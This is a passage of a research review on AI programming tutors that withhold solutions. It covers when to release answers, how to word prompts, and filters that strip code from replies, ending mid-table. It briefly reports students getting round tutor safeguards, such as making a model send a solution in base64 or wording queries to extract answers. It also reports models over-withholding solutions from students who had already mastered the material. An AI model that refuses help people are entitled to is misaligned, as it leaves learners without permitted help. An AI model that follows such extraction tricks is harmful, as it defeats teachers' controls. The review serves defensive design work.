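The tutor answers directly when $g=1$. When $g=0$, it asks about the missing concepts, including at least one whose immediate prerequisites the student already knows. For example, the averaging exercise might require variables, loops, running totals and `if` statements. If a student had mastered everything except `if` statements, the tutor would ask about those, and it could give the program to a student who had mastered all four concepts.

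Zhao and colleagues argue that a tutor should sometimes give the solution, because practising what they already know wastes students' time, and students have good reasons to skip a routine step or check a result. With ordinary tutoring prompts, models often withhold the solution from these students. When simulated students had mastered everything and nobody was trying to trick the model, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the solution only 39% of the time, though GPT-5 always did. With the rule built into the system, every model they tested gave the solution every time.

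However, the tests covered only linear algebra. The simulated students had either mastered a concept or not, and the system knew which. A real tutor has to estimate this. Khanmigo estimates it from practice history. In one experiment, it received the student's level on prerequisite skills, along with instructions to suggest reviewing weak ones and show a worked example. Students then got the next question right about 2.7% more often, with a margin of error of 2.5%. This small gain could have come from the worked example alone.

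Teachers usually set an exercise to teach something students have not yet mastered. A rule that reserves the solution for students who have mastered the material therefore withholds it from nearly everyone who is stuck and gives it to those who need it least. *Partnering with AI* (2025) proposes almost the opposite. Among students whose programs still fail the tests, weaker students get more explicit help, including partial code, and stronger students get broader hints. Students whose programs pass can see complete code, which is safe because they have already written a solution.

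Zhao and colleagues cite Lehmann and colleagues in support of their rule, but the research on worked examples is evidence against it. A trial could settle this by assigning students to tutors with or without that rule and later testing the students without help.

### Release by the teacher's permission

Teachers know what an exercise is for, and counting attempts can't show that. The instructor who banned copied code in one course and encouraged it in another was already applying a rule of this kind. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026), which describes the design of a university assistant called PeteChat, recommends that instructors be able to configure the tutor, monitor it and review its use. This recommendation is not evidence that students learn more with such a tutor.

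The rule assumes that the teacher has the time and information to decide. Approving each request would be unworkable in a large course. Students in the C course pressed "See Solution" 1,049 times in nine days for a single lab. A teacher can manage permission for a whole exercise, which is in effect what the course gave by allowing the button. But that permission applies equally to a student who has been stuck for an hour and one who has just opened the page.

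Teachers also have to choose between risking an occasional leaked solution and risking over-blocking, which means removing or refusing help a student should have received. Pisan treats over-blocking as more harmful. A teacher who agrees could set the conditions for each exercise in advance, perhaps releasing solutions to practice work after three relevant attempts and to graded work after the deadline. The software would then only have to determine what counts as an attempt.

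## How should the prompt be written so that the model withholds the solution?

The prompt should tell the model what help to give, because forbidding the solution doesn't specify what to write instead. Developers of AI tutors have also changed the prompt's other contents, the layout of the reply and the number of prompts. Most of the evidence comes from tools that combined several of these techniques, so it is often unclear which one helped.

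### Say what the reply should contain

The Aalto prompt asked GPT-3.5 for "suggestions on how I could fix my code" and then told it to leave out the corrected code. The corrected code is the most complete answer to that request, so the model could obey the prohibition only by giving a worse answer. Heickal and Lan avoided this conflict by asking for a brief hint "explaining why the code is failing", which a model can give in full without writing any code.

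Heickal and Lan generated their hints with GPT-4o-mini and used GPT-4.1 to judge 442 of them. It rated 92.5% as helpful and found none that explicitly revealed a solution. If the judge missed nothing, the true leak rate is probably below 1%. GPT-4o-mini leaked far more often in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, but the prompt wording may not explain the gap. Heickal and Lan's software requested a hint automatically when a submission failed, so students could not ask for more, whereas Hossain and colleagues wrote some of their queries to extract an answer.

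Students who received these hints also finished more exercises. After a failed submission, the software randomly gave the student a hint, an input meant to make the program fail, or only the usual test results. Across 215 students and 17 labs, the odds of eventually solving a problem were about 2.33 times as high with hints as with test results alone. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 80% of students solved a problem with test results alone, about 90% would solve it with hints. Heickal and Lan call this an association and don't claim that the hints caused it, because students got feedback only after a failure. They also didn't measure whether students could solve a new problem later.

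The failing inputs helped less. For the averaging exercise, a good failing input would be a 0 typed first, which gives away no code. Only 66% of the inputs exposed a real mistake, and 24% came with an expected result that even the correct solution didn't produce. Software could catch these wrong expected results by running each input on the teacher's solution before the student sees it.

A prompt can also restrict help too much. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI in CS50*, compared two prompts for the CS50 duck, a chatbot for Harvard's introductory course that about 211,000 students had used by November 2024. The new prompt told the model to encourage the student and ask leading questions, without diagnosing errors or giving next steps. Twenty-nine people who had taught the course compared the two prompts' replies to 50 real student queries.

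| Student's query | Preferred the old prompt | Preferred leading questions | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| Debugging | 53% | 46% | 2% |
| Error messages | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| Introductory coding | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| Concepts | 26% | 27% | 46% |

For debugging, which is what the student with the averaging exercise needs, the staff slightly preferred the old prompt. Some complained that the old prompt did the student's thinking, and others that the new one gave too little direction. The staff were judging single replies, not counting leaks, but their opinions agree with the trial by Eastwood and colleagues, in which students preferred brief explanations to questions alone. A prompt could ask the model to point to one line, explain the relevant concept in a sentence and ask a question.

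### Be careful with the reference solution

A teacher usually has a correct solution that could go in the prompt. While trying out prompts, Hellas and colleagues noticed that including one often led the model to explain it and made the model more likely to repeat it. They give no figures for either effect.

But a model without a reference solution may misdiagnose the program, as GPT-3.5 often did at Aalto. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had CodeAid's model write a corrected program before it suggested any fixes. They report that this significantly improved the accuracy of the suggestions, but again give no figures. To reduce false corrections, Gabelmann, Jahn and colleagues put a sample solution in their prompt for feedback on students' attempts (*Modularizing Educational LLM-Agency for Fostering Responsible Learning Assistance*, 2026).

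One compromise is to give a solution without the part worth copying. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), the researchers wanted to give a model partial solutions to two sets of hard test problems as hints, so they had a second model rewrite each solution to stop just before the final step. On inspection, only six of the rewritten solutions still stated the answer. Removing the final step works for a problem whose answer is a number, but in a programming exercise nearly every line of the solution is worth copying.

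For a programming exercise, a teacher could replace the solution in the prompt with a note on likely mistakes, like those in the Turkish trial's guarded prompt. For the averaging exercise, the note might read "Students often forget the case of no numbers." The software could also run the student's program and add the result to the prompt, such as "Stops with an error when the first input is 0." Either would point the model to the bug without giving it a program to repeat. None of these studies compared notes or test results with a full solution.

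Other material can leak too. Hossain and colleagues' Llama model drew nearly complete code from lab instructions. The CS50 duck searches lecture captions, which seem less likely to contain homework answers.

Another choice is whether to include the student's own message in the prompt. The Aalto prompt left it out. *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) instead describes a tutor at Ashoka University in India that required students to explain their approach, what they had tried and which point confused them before it gave any help. Over three weeks, students moved from messages like "My code doesn't work" to specific questions about, for example, when a recursive function stops. The study had no comparison group, and some students just reworded their requests for solutions.

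### Set the level of help for each reply

The CS50 duck's original system prompt was close to 1,000 tokens long and included an instruction not to give direct solutions. Of about 10 million messages, 22% contained a code block, as did 48% of conversations. Liu, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "instruction dilution", meaning that the model follows each rule less reliably when the prompt contains many detailed ones. That fits the experiments on prompts with many rules, but the team did not try the same requests with a shorter prompt. The figures also include harmless code examples, so they don't measure how often the duck gave away solutions.

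Code blocks were concentrated in certain conversations. There were about 7.5 messages per conversation, so if each had an independent 22% chance of containing code, the share of conversations with code would be roughly

$$1-(1-0.22)^{7.5}\approx 0.84.$$

The actual share was just over half of that. Conversations vary in length, which explains some of the difference. Some students probably asked for code more often, and a model that has already written code in a conversation may be more likely to write it again.

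This is a reason to give the model a fresh instruction at every turn, as Pisan's tutor does. The instruction can be one sentence placed after the student's message, such as "In this reply, point to one line and ask one question about it." The software can then raise the level of help when the student is stuck by changing only this sentence. If the model's interface allows it, the software should send the sentence as the operator's instruction rather than as part of the student's message.

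The evidence that repeating an instruction helps is weak, since the tool Taylor and colleagues studied often leaked solution code despite a repeated prohibition. Mentioning solution code may also make the model more likely to write it, so a reminder should probably describe the help the teacher wants instead.

### Let the model plan before it replies

Having the model write a plan first can influence the hint it gives. Gabelmann and colleagues built this step into a tutor called MALA. When a student asks for a hint, the model first writes a hidden passage about the student's progress and the smallest piece of information that would help. It then writes the hint, which is all the student sees. When a student submits an attempt, the model must classify it as correct, partly correct or incorrect before writing feedback. Gabelmann and colleagues describe the design but don't measure how often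 the tutor reveals the solution.

Telling a reasoning model to think step by step may add little, because it does so anyway. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that an explicit request for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve models' success at a different task, working out a text-matching pattern from examples. A planning field could still be useful for a tutor because it can direct the model to a question it might not otherwise consider, such as "What is the one thing this student has overlooked?"

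The plan has the same drawback as a reference solution. If the model writes the corrected program in the plan, that program is part of the text it continues when it writes the hint. The prompt can reduce this risk by asking for the plan in words rather than code.

### Leave no field for code

Software can require a *structured output*, a reply divided into named fields, and show the student only some of the fields. CodeAid hid its corrected programs this way, and at first displayed only a list of what the model had changed and why. After a mid-semester update, CodeAid compared the corrected program with the student's, marked the lines that needed to change, and had the model explain each mark.

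Kazemitabaar and colleagues examined 1,749 of CodeAid's replies. The function for fixing programs never displayed code. Two other functions, which answered questions more freely, produced all 37 replies (2%) that contained a solution of one to three lines. This suggests the layout matters, although students also asked those functions for different things.

A response without code can still reveal the answer. CodeAid's function for helping students write programs replied in pseudo-code, but in 53% of 77 sampled uses it gave the exact solution to the student's request. A line of Python can also appear in a response field meant for ordinary text, but not in one that accepts only a line number or one concept from a fixed list.

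### Show examples of good replies

Examples can show what is hard to state as a rule, such as how much a hint should reveal. Every CodeAid prompt contained at least one example of a request and a reply, mainly to set the format. Liu, Zhao and colleagues added four example conversations to the duck's new prompt. They also trained a version of GPT-4o-mini on 50 conversations, including some in which the tutor politely declined to write code. In autumn 2024, 72 teaching staff chatted with pairs of these tutors and chose the better one in each pair.

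They preferred each of the new versions to the original about 60% of the time. The 480 comparisons covered three pairs of versions, about 160 each, so the margin of error on that 60% is about 8 percentage points. The difference between the trained model and the version with four examples was too small to be sure of. The version with examples also had the instruction to ask leading questions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

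Examples lengthen every request, which raises the cost and could make the model follow the other instructions less closely. They should come from a different exercise than the student's, so that the model doesn't reveal the solution if it repeats one.

### Split one prompt into several

A tutor may need to explain a concept freely to one student and withhold a fix from another. A single prompt for both cases needs rules for each, and the model has to apply the right ones. Gabelmann and colleagues argue for separate prompts. In MALA, the model first classifies the student's message in a separate request, and the software then passes the message to a prompt for hints, explanations or feedback, or to a fallback for everything else. A teacher can then tighten the rules for hints without making explanations worse. But if the model misclassifies a request for a solution as a question about a concept,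 the message goes to the prompt with looser rules.

CodeAid let students choose the type of help by pressing a button to ask a general question, ask about their code, have code explained, fix a program or get help writing one. Separating these functions also made it easier to see which needed work. Replies were correct 79% of the time overall, ranging from 95% for explaining code to 63% for fixing it. Students could still get around the separation, and 73 of the sampled requests to the general question function asked directly for code.

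The CS50 team has proposed choosing a shorter prompt for each type of query. Its 2025–26 course for schools has separate buttons for help with failed commands and for feedback on a program's design. The programme of SIGCSE 2026, a computing education conference, describes the duck as troubleshooting "without giving outright solutions".

### The study modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

AI companies have built similar tutors for the general public. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT mode that replies with hints and guiding questions. The mode ran on system instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and scientists. OpenAI used instructions because it could revise them quickly, even though the behaviour would be inconsistent. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

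Google had already concluded that "simply improving prompting wasn't enough", according to its *Guided Learning in Gemini*. It trained a family of models for teaching, called LearnLM, and built their abilities into Gemini 2.5. *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026) still included the resulting mode, Guided Learning, among Google's tools for schools in June 2026. Anthropic introduced a Learning Mode for Claude in April 2025 (Engadget, *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer stey by step*). It asks guiding questions and encourages students to reflect (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*). None of these sources gives a leak rate for the modes.

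ChatGPT's study mode has changed the most. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for under-18s with reminders for students who seem to be taking a shortcut on homework, and Study Hours, during which new chats start in study mode. Common Sense Media's independent assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, tested it in 80 runs of mathematics and history homework. In study mode, ChatGPT showed a menu that included "Show me the answer" in 43% of replies on one test account and 90% on another. If testers did not choose that option, ChatGPT typically guided them through the work.

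With study mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, although it showed a homework reminder in 91% of them. Students could leave study mode during Study Hours by deleting "@study" from the start of a message. Because OpenAI lets students make this choice, the resulting solutions aren't leaks, but a teacher who recommends study mode for homework can't rely on it to withhold solutions.

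### Rewriting a weak prompt

The replies below are illustrative and do not come from a test. A weak prompt for the averaging exercise might look like this:

```text
Write a program that reads numbers until the user types 0 and then
prints their average, or a message if there are no numbers.
```

[the student's eight lines]

How can I fix my code? Do not include the corrected code.
```

An illustrative reply would explain the division by zero and then give the full eleven-line program. The prompt opens with a request for a program and ends with a request for a fix, and only the last sentence works against them. The first change is to replace the last line with a description of the help:

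```text
Explain in one sentence why the code fails. Then ask one question
that helps the student decide what to do about it.
```

One example reply is "Your program crashes when the user types 0 first, because `count` is still 0 when you divide by it. What could you check before that line?" This contains no code and may be ideal for a student who has been stuck for an hour, but it reveals too much for a first hint because the student no longer has to find the bug.

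The next version goes in the system prompt, and the student's code arrives separately in the user's message. It describes the exercise instead of repeating the command to write a program, and it includes a teacher's note:

```text
You help beginners find mistakes in their own Python programs.

The student's program should read numbers until the user types 0 and
then print their average, or a message if there are no numbers.

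Teacher's note: students often forget the case of no numbers.
```

After the student's message, the software adds the instruction for this turn:

```text
In this reply, point to one line and ask one question about it.
Let the student find out what is wrong.
```

For example, the model could reply, "Look at your last line. What values do `total` and `count` have there if the first thing the user types is 0?" The student then has to trace the program to find the bug.

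The last version adds a plan, fixed fields and an example from another exercise:

```text
Fill in these fields:
plan: what has the student overlooked? Answer in words.
line: a line number
concept: loop, condition, division or input
question: one question of at most 25 words

Example, from an exercise about finding the largest number in a list:
plan: The student has not thought about an empty list.
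line: 2
concept: condition
question: What is the first item if the list has nothing in it?
```

With this version, the model might reply with the plan "The student has not considered what happens when `count` is 0", line 8, the concept "division" and the question "If the user types 0 first, what do you divide by here?" The software hides the plan from the student, highlights line 8 and shows the concept and the question. If the student is still stuck after a real attempt, the software can change the next turn's instruction to "Explain the mistake in words and leave the repair to the student." A question such as "What does `while` do?" would go to a separate prompt that allows a full explanation.

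### Which choices have researchers tested alone?

None of these studies changed one of the seven choices by itself and counted leaks. The chemistry comparison by Ahtisham and colleagues comes closest, but it added a prohibition and an alternative together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the instruction to ask leading questions by itself, but measured only which replies staff preferred. The findings about reference solutions come from informal trials during development. Instructions for each turn, hidden plans, fields without code and separate prompts are used in practice for plausible reasons, but these studies haven't isolated their effects.

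*PRIME* (2026) suggests a better test, though it studied prompts that help models carry out algorithms. It removed one part of the prompt at a time and measured accuracy again. Removing the worked examples lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters, but by only 2.3 for one with 120 billion. Removing the list of constraints lowered it by 18.4 and 4.6 points respectively, and removing the format instructions lowered it by 4.6 and 0.7. If tutors follow the same pattern, a teacher with a large recent model may need only a few of these choices. A teacher could check by running the same set of student requests with and without each part.

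### What a prompt cannot guarantee

A well-tested prompt can stop working when the model changes. After the CS50 duck moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the share of messages with code blocks rose from 20% to 25%, which the team had not expected. Different students and exercises may account for some of the rise, but teachers should still repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

A prompt also has no effect on other chatbots. The course that used CodeAid banned ChatGPT for coursework, but in an anonymous survey of 200 students afterwards, 38% said they had used both tools and 19% said they had used only ChatGPT.

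A prompt only makes leaks less likely, so some will still occur in a large course. Students sent CodeAid 8,132 questions in one semester. At a leak rate of 1%, about 80 of the replies would have contained a solution. A prompt also cannot stop a reply once the model has written it.

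## How can code be removed from a reply before the student sees it?

When software finds code in a finished reply, it can delete the code, have a model rewrite the reply without it, or discard the reply and request another. Deletion is the simplest option. Hellas and colleagues suggested it in 2023 but did not test it.

### Deleting fenced blocks

A minimal filter reads the reply line by line and skips everything between two fences:

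```text
inside = false
for each line of the reply:
    if the line starts with three backticks:
        inside = not inside
    else if not inside:
        show the line to the student
```

The filter removes the program from the leaking reply about the averaging exercise but leaves "Here is the corrected code:" with nothing after it, so the student will probably think the tutor is broken. A rule that also deletes the line before a code block if that line ends in a colon would delete the rest of this reply, because the explanation is on the same line. Deleting only the last sentence before the block would work here, but not if the reply continued after the block with "The new condition catches the case of no numbers", which makes no sense without the code.

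The filter also deletes harmless blocks. A tutor might use one to show what the program should print for the inputs 4, 8 and 0, or to quote the student's own loop. *InverseCoder* (2024), a paper on training models to write code, notes that when a reply contains several pieces of code, those after the first are usually tests or usage examples. Software could keep any block that matches a continuous passage of the student's program, since the student already has that code. It would need other rules for sample output and general examples.

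Some code blocks get past this filter. *Code Fence Syntax*, a discussion on the forum for the CommonMark version of Markdown, quotes the rule that a fence is at least three backticks or at least three tildes (~). The filter ignores tildes, so it leaves blocks fenced with them in the reply. A longer fence can also enclose a shorter one, and the filter then treats the inner fence as the end of the block and shows the student the code inside.

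According to *A problem with backtick code fences*, another discussion on that forum, a block with no closing fence continues to the end of the document. A reply could contain an unclosed block if it reaches its length limit in the middle of a program. The filter above handles this correctly because `inside` stays true. But a common shortcut, deleting whatever is between pairs of fences, would find no pair and leave the program in place.

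Markdown also treats lines indented by four spaces as code, and a fence can be indented under a numbered step, so its line starts with spaces. It's safer to find blocks with a Markdown parser, the kind of software that formats the reply for display. *code block utils.rs*, a source file written in Rust, uses one to find fenced, indented and nested blocks. It deliberately ignores inline code, which is short code between single backticks within a sentence. Deleting inline code would turn "because `count` is still 0" into "because is still 0", but keeping it can let a one-line repair reach the student.

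Finally, a model can write code without marking it as code. *InverseCoder* found such code with a syntax check, which tests whether a reply follows the grammar of a programming language. A tutor's reply mixes code with English, so software would have to check short runs of lines. Some English would pass, since "Great" and "not yet" are valid Python expressions. A workable rule might require several valid lines in a row, with an equals sign or a function call in at least one.

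### CodeHelp's three prompts

Liffiton and colleagues wanted CodeHelp to explain problems, withhold complete solutions, detect when a question lacked information, and decline questions unrelated to the course. The models available in early 2023 could not do all of this consistently from a single prompt, so CodeHelp uses three prompts.

CodeHelp's first prompt has the model check whether the student has supplied enough information. The model writes out its reasoning, then either asks for what is missing or summarises the request in words and ends with "OK." This check can be wrong, and a student could get stuck answering repeated requests for clarification, so CodeHelp generates an answer at the same time. If the model asks for clarification, the student sees that request with the answer below it, labelled as an attempt.

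The second prompt produces the answer. It tells the model not to include example code blocks, give a corrected version of the student's program, or write code for the student. It then asks how the model would guide the student "without providing example code". The software also adds a sentence with this rule to the student's question, so the model receives essentially the same rule five times.

The teacher can also list keywords to avoid, because models often suggest techniques that the course has not covered. For example, a teacher who wants students to add up a list with a loop could ban Python's `sum()` function. Liffiton and colleagues added this feature partway through the semester, after unfamiliar methods had confused some students. The instructor reported that it largely solved the problem.

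The model still broke both kinds of rule, so CodeHelp generates two drafts, scores each on whether it contains a code block or a banned keyword, and keeps the better one. If that draft contains a code block, CodeHelp sends it to a model with the third prompt, which asks for a version that has no code blocks and explains what the student should do. CodeHelp doesn't do the same for banned keywords, so if both drafts mention `sum()`, the student presumably sees it.

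Liffiton and colleagues chose rewriting over deletion to avoid leaving references to missing code. The model can also put the important parts of the code into words. For the averaging exercise, a rewritten reply might look like this:

> You're very close! Your program crashes when the user enters no numbers, because `count` is still 0 and you divide by it. You can fix this by checking whether `count` is 0 before the last line. If it is, the program should print the message from the exercise. Otherwise, it should print the average.

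The reply reads well, but it gives the student the whole fix in words. The third prompt makes this more likely because it includes an instruction to explain what the student should do.

Rewriting can also leave traces of the deleted code. Sheese and colleagues include an exchange about removing the middle of a string, in which the reply ends with a note that `//` performs integer division, although `//` appears nowhere else in the reply. The note probably refers to a code block in an earlier draft.

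CodeHelp used two models. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which was fast and cheap, handled the first two prompts. Liffiton and colleagues could not find a prompt that made it remove code reliably, so they used text-davinci-003 for the rewriting, a slower and more expensive model that succeeded "in nearly all cases". They don't explain the difference or give a success rate. One possible reason is that the rewriting prompt contains the program, so a model that tends to supply code has a complete program to copy. Both models are now obsolete, and a developer would have to test whether a current one can remove code reliably.

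CodeHelp also lets inline code through, since its filter looks only for code blocks and its main prompt asks for inline formatting. Liffiton and colleagues print an exchange in which a student tried to delete a character from a string with `word.remove(character)`, a method Python strings don't have. The reply explained the error and gave the call `word.replace(character, '')`, which is nearly the entire fix.

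### How much does a second draft help?

Suppose that each draft leaks a solution with probability 65%, the rate for GPT-3.5 at Aalto, and that the two drafts are independent. The probability that both leak is

$$0.65^2\approx 0.42,$$

so choosing the better draft would reduce leaks by about a third.

Real drafts are not independent, because the model writes both from the same prompt. Some requests are much more likely than others to produce a program. If $p$ is the leak probability for a particular request, the share of requests for which both drafts leak is

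$$E[p^2]=(E[p])^2+\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where $E$ means the average over all requests and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much $p$ varies between them. The first term is the 42%, and the second can only add to it. For example, if half the requests leaked 95% of the time and the other half 35%, the average would still be 65%, but both drafts would leak for 51% of requests. If some requests always leaked and the rest never did, both would leak for 65%, and the second draft would achieve nothing. It would also achieve almost nothing at temperature 0, where the two drafts would be nearly identical.

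The Aalto figure of 65% covers only model solutions, but CodeHelp marks down a draft for any code block. At Aalto, 99% of replies contained some code. If 99% of CodeHelp's drafts contained a code block, both drafts would contain one 98% of the time, even if they were independent. CodeHelp's prompt forbids code more insistently than the Aalto prompt, so the share of its drafts with code was probably lower. Liffiton and colleagues don't report that share. They say only that the rewriting step runs "at times".

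Rewriting probably provides most of the protection. If 42% of replies still contained solution code after two drafts, and rewriting failed to remove it one time in twenty, about 2% of replies would still contain it. Without the second draft, about 3% would.

### CodeHelp in the classroom

Liffiton and colleagues ran CodeHelp for 12 weeks in spring 2023, in an introductory computing and data science course with 52 students. Of these, 49 used it at least once, sending 2,591 queries in total. After removing near-duplicates, Sheese and colleagues found that half of the queries asked how to write something for an assignment and another 40% asked for help with faulty code. In about 14% of queries, the student had copied most or all of the question from the exercise, so the model often received the exercise's instruction to write a program.

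Neither paper measured how often solutions got past the filter. The instructor, who was one of the researchers, wrote that CodeHelp did not "give away the answer", and one student said it "never handed me the answer on a silver platter". Sheese and colleagues state that CodeHelp will not provide solution code no matter how a student words the query, but they analysed the students' queries, not the replies. They also found that students who used CodeHelp more did somewhat better in the course (a correlation of 0.38), but this doesn't show that the tool helped them learn.

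Of the 45 students who answered the survey, 80% agreed that CodeHelp had helped them complete their work and 63% that it had helped them learn the material. Fourteen said they had difficulty using it, often because they didn't know how to ask about a problem they didn't understand.

*Desirable Characteristics for AI Teaching Assistants in Programming Education* (Denny, MacNeil and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger deployment of CodeHelp later in 2023, using GPT-4, in which 813 students at the University of Auckland sent 6,051 queries over 13 days. In one task, students asked for help with a C function that should detect repeated values in an array. The function compared each value with itself, so it always found a repeat. One reply printed in the paper contains no code block, so it would not trigger CodeHelp's filter, but it gives the student the complete repair by saying to start the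 inner loop from `i + 1` instead of `i`.

Most students rated the replies as correct and helpful. Many also wrote that they wanted guidance rather than finished solutions, though they gave these opinions in a graded lab exercise.

Developers can build on this design using CodeHelp's source code, which is publicly available in *Gen-Ed*, a framework for educational tools that use language models.

### Rewriting every reply

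DCC Sidekick, the chat tool for C students at the University of New South Wales, adapts CodeHelp's third prompt. Following instructions that Renzella and colleagues print, a model checks whether a reply contains a code block and, if it does, rewrites the reply with the code explained in words. Otherwise, the model repeats the reply unchanged.

In CodeHelp, ordinary software looks for code blocks and calls the rewriting model only when it finds one. DCC Sidekick sends every reply through a model. This is easier to build, and the model might remove code that a search for code fences would miss. But it means generating every reply twice, and the model could alter a good hint while copying it or fail to remove the code. DCC Sidekick's replies came from GPT-3.5-turbo, and if the same model did the rewriting, Liffiton and colleagues' experience suggests it would have been unreliable.

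Over seven weeks, 959 students used DCC Sidekick in 11,222 sessions, and it generated 17,982 responses. Renzella and colleagues don't report how many contained solutions, before or after the rewriting. About a quarter of the sessions included follow-up questions, which CodeHelp didn't allow. To answer a follow-up, a chat tool has to send the model the earlier conversation. It should send the rewritten replies instead of the original drafts, or the deleted program will still be in the model's input.

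A related design has the model check its own draft against all the tutor's rules. *Iris* (Bassner, Frankford and Krusche, 2024) describes a tutor at the Technical University of Munich whose rules forbid code, pseudo-code and concrete steps. If a draft breaks the rules, the model refines it or gives less help until it complies. This could catch a solution written in words, which a search for code blocks would miss. But GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote and judged the drafts, and the paper doesn't report how often solutions still reached students. In the paper's survey of 121 students, 44% agreed that Iris directly helped with their problems and 28% disagreed.

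### A detector made of rules

Pisan's tutor for two data structures courses uses fixed rules to decide which code to remove. The courses teach C++, so the detector flags a fenced block if it is long enough and looks like C++. The signs include type keywords together with braces and semicolons, and certain function signatures (the line that gives a function's name and inputs). The detector also decodes text in formats such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Pisan added this step because the logs contained a case where someone got the model to send the answer in that form.

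The detector has two modes. The strict one applies when the hint ladder allows no code for the current turn.

| Content of the reply | Lenient mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| A full C++ program in a block | Removed | Removed |
| A program encoded as base64 | Removed | Removed |
| A function signature alone | Allowed | Removed |
| A template with blanks to fill in | Allowed | Removed |
| Pseudo-code without braces or semicolons | Allowed | Allowed |

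Pisan originally had only the lenient mode, so that students could see short illustrations. When pressed for code in later tests with simulated students, the model produced signatures and partly blank templates that were too short or incomplete for the detector to flag. A template can give away most of an exercise if the structure is the hard part, so a turn that allows no code needs the stricter rules.

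The rules always give the same result for the same text, so developers can test them exhaustively. A student can't talk the detector into making an exception, as they might with a language model. The detector also runs almost instantly, so it is practical for *streaming*, where the student sees the reply as the model writes it. CodeHelp has to finish both drafts before it can compare them, but Pisan's software can show ordinary sentences immediately and hold back text only when a code fence opens. When the fence closes, the detector examines the block, and the software either shows it or replaces it with a sentence in the tutor's usual voice.

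By then, the student may already have read "Here is the corrected code:", so the replacement has to make sense after those words. For the averaging exercise, it could be "Actually, try writing this part yourself first." The software also needs a rule for a fence that never closes. The safest rule is probably to wait until the reply ends and then treat everything after the fence as one block.

Pisan acknowledges three kinds of solution that the detector misses, including one split across several code fences, where each piece may be too short to flag, and one in a different programming language, which the student can translate. The eleven-line Python program for the averaging exercise contains no braces or semicolons, so the detector would probably let it through. A Python course would need to check for different signs, such as a line ending in a colon followed by indented lines.

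The third is a solution in plain prose. "Before the last line, check whether `count` is 0" has none of the features of code. Adding words to the list of signs would not help much, because a good hint about this exercise also mentions `count` and 0. Pisan relies on a judge to catch these cases.

### Deleting, rewriting or starting again

Software can tell the model what was wrong with a draft and ask for a new one, instead of repairing the draft itself. Pisan's tutor does this once when the judge asks for a revision. If the new draft still contains forbidden code, the student gets a standard message that points to something useful.

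Hossain and colleagues' tutor, EduGuard, also allows one new draft before it refuses and offers guidance. It leaked on 9.8% of restricted queries, compared with 13.2% without its verifier, a separate model that checks the reply's claims against course materials. The confidence intervals overlap, and the verifier mainly looks for unsupported claims, so this is weak evidence that regeneration reduces leaks. Removing the step that chooses the kind of help before the model writes anything had a larger effect, raising the leak rate to 27.0%. EduGuard also unnecessarily refused or regenerated 9.7% of safe replies.

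The three methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Added delay | Added cost | Damage to the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Almost none, and streaming still works | Almost none | References to missing code, and harmless examples lost |
| Rewriting | The time to write a second reply | One model call for each reply with code, or for every reply in DCC Sidekick | The code may survive as precise instructions in words |
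| Regeneration | The time to write a second reply, or longer if that also fails | One call with the full prompt for each new draft | Good explanations may disappear along with the code |

None of these studies compared the three methods on the same drafts, so the table is based on how the methods work, not on measured differences. Regeneration has a clear advantage over rewriting because the new prompt doesn't have to contain the leaked program. The software can describe the violation in a sentence and ask for a different kind of help. But the new draft may well leak code again because it answers the same request that produced the first leak. Two of CodeHelp's drafts are not independent for the same reason.

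Cost is rarely the deciding factor. In 2023, CodeHelp cost about $0.002 per query with the GPT-3.5 models, including the occasional rewriting, and Liffiton and colleagues estimated that a semester for 50 students would cost less than $10. The Auckland deployment, which used GPT-4 and served 813 students, cost $510, or about 8 cents per query. That total was equivalent to a little over 30 hours of a teaching assistant's time. Delay is harder to avoid, because the student either sees nothing while waiting for a second reply or watches the tutor replace text already on the screen.

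Tutoring software could combine these methods by running a detector on each draft, asking for one new draft if it finds forbidden code, and checking that draft too. If the new draft also fails, the software can show a hint that the teacher wrote in advance. For the averaging exercise, the hint could be "Go through your program on paper, with 0 as the first number." CodeHelp doesn't check its replies again after rewriting them, and its designers knew that the rewriting did not always succeed.

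## How can a system tell whether a reply without code still gives the solution away?

Deleting code leaves the words around it, and the words can contain the whole solution. Suppose the student with the averaging exercise gets this reply:

> Good work on the loop! The last line should run only if the user typed at least one number. Put a condition around it, and print the message from the exercise in the other case.

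This reply contains no code and names no variable, but it gives the exact fix. Rewording it as a question doesn't help much, as in "What if you checked for numbers before dividing, and printed the message if there were none?" A good hint would be "What does the last line do if the user types 0 first?" All three replies are about the same line and the same missing case, so a system can only tell them apart by their meaning.

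Spoken tutors show the problem clearly, because speech has no code blocks to remove. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, recorded 23 German fifth- and sixth-graders talking to a Gemini tutor while they worked in Scratch, a language in which children program with visual blocks. The prompt told the tutor not to reveal the solution. None of its 1,170 turns about the tasks contained a complete solution, but 28.5% contained a correct and concrete next step, such as "Drag the 'change x by 10' block under 'when right arrow key pressed'." The task was to make a starfish move with the arrow keys, so that step completes the code for the right arrow key. Jacobs and colleagues note that several turns together could still have added up to a full solution. The leak rate per turn could be anywhere from 0% to 28.5%, depending on whether a leak means a complete solution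 or any correct, concrete next step.

To catch leaks like these, a system needs a limit on how much help the student may get at that moment and a way to judge what a reply means. Two systems from 2026 have both.

### A ceiling on the hint ladder

For the averaging exercise, Pisan's eight-level hint ladder could look like this.

| Level | Help allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Encouragement | "Your loop works. Keep going." |
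| H1 | Restating the problem | "The exercise also covers the case of no numbers." |
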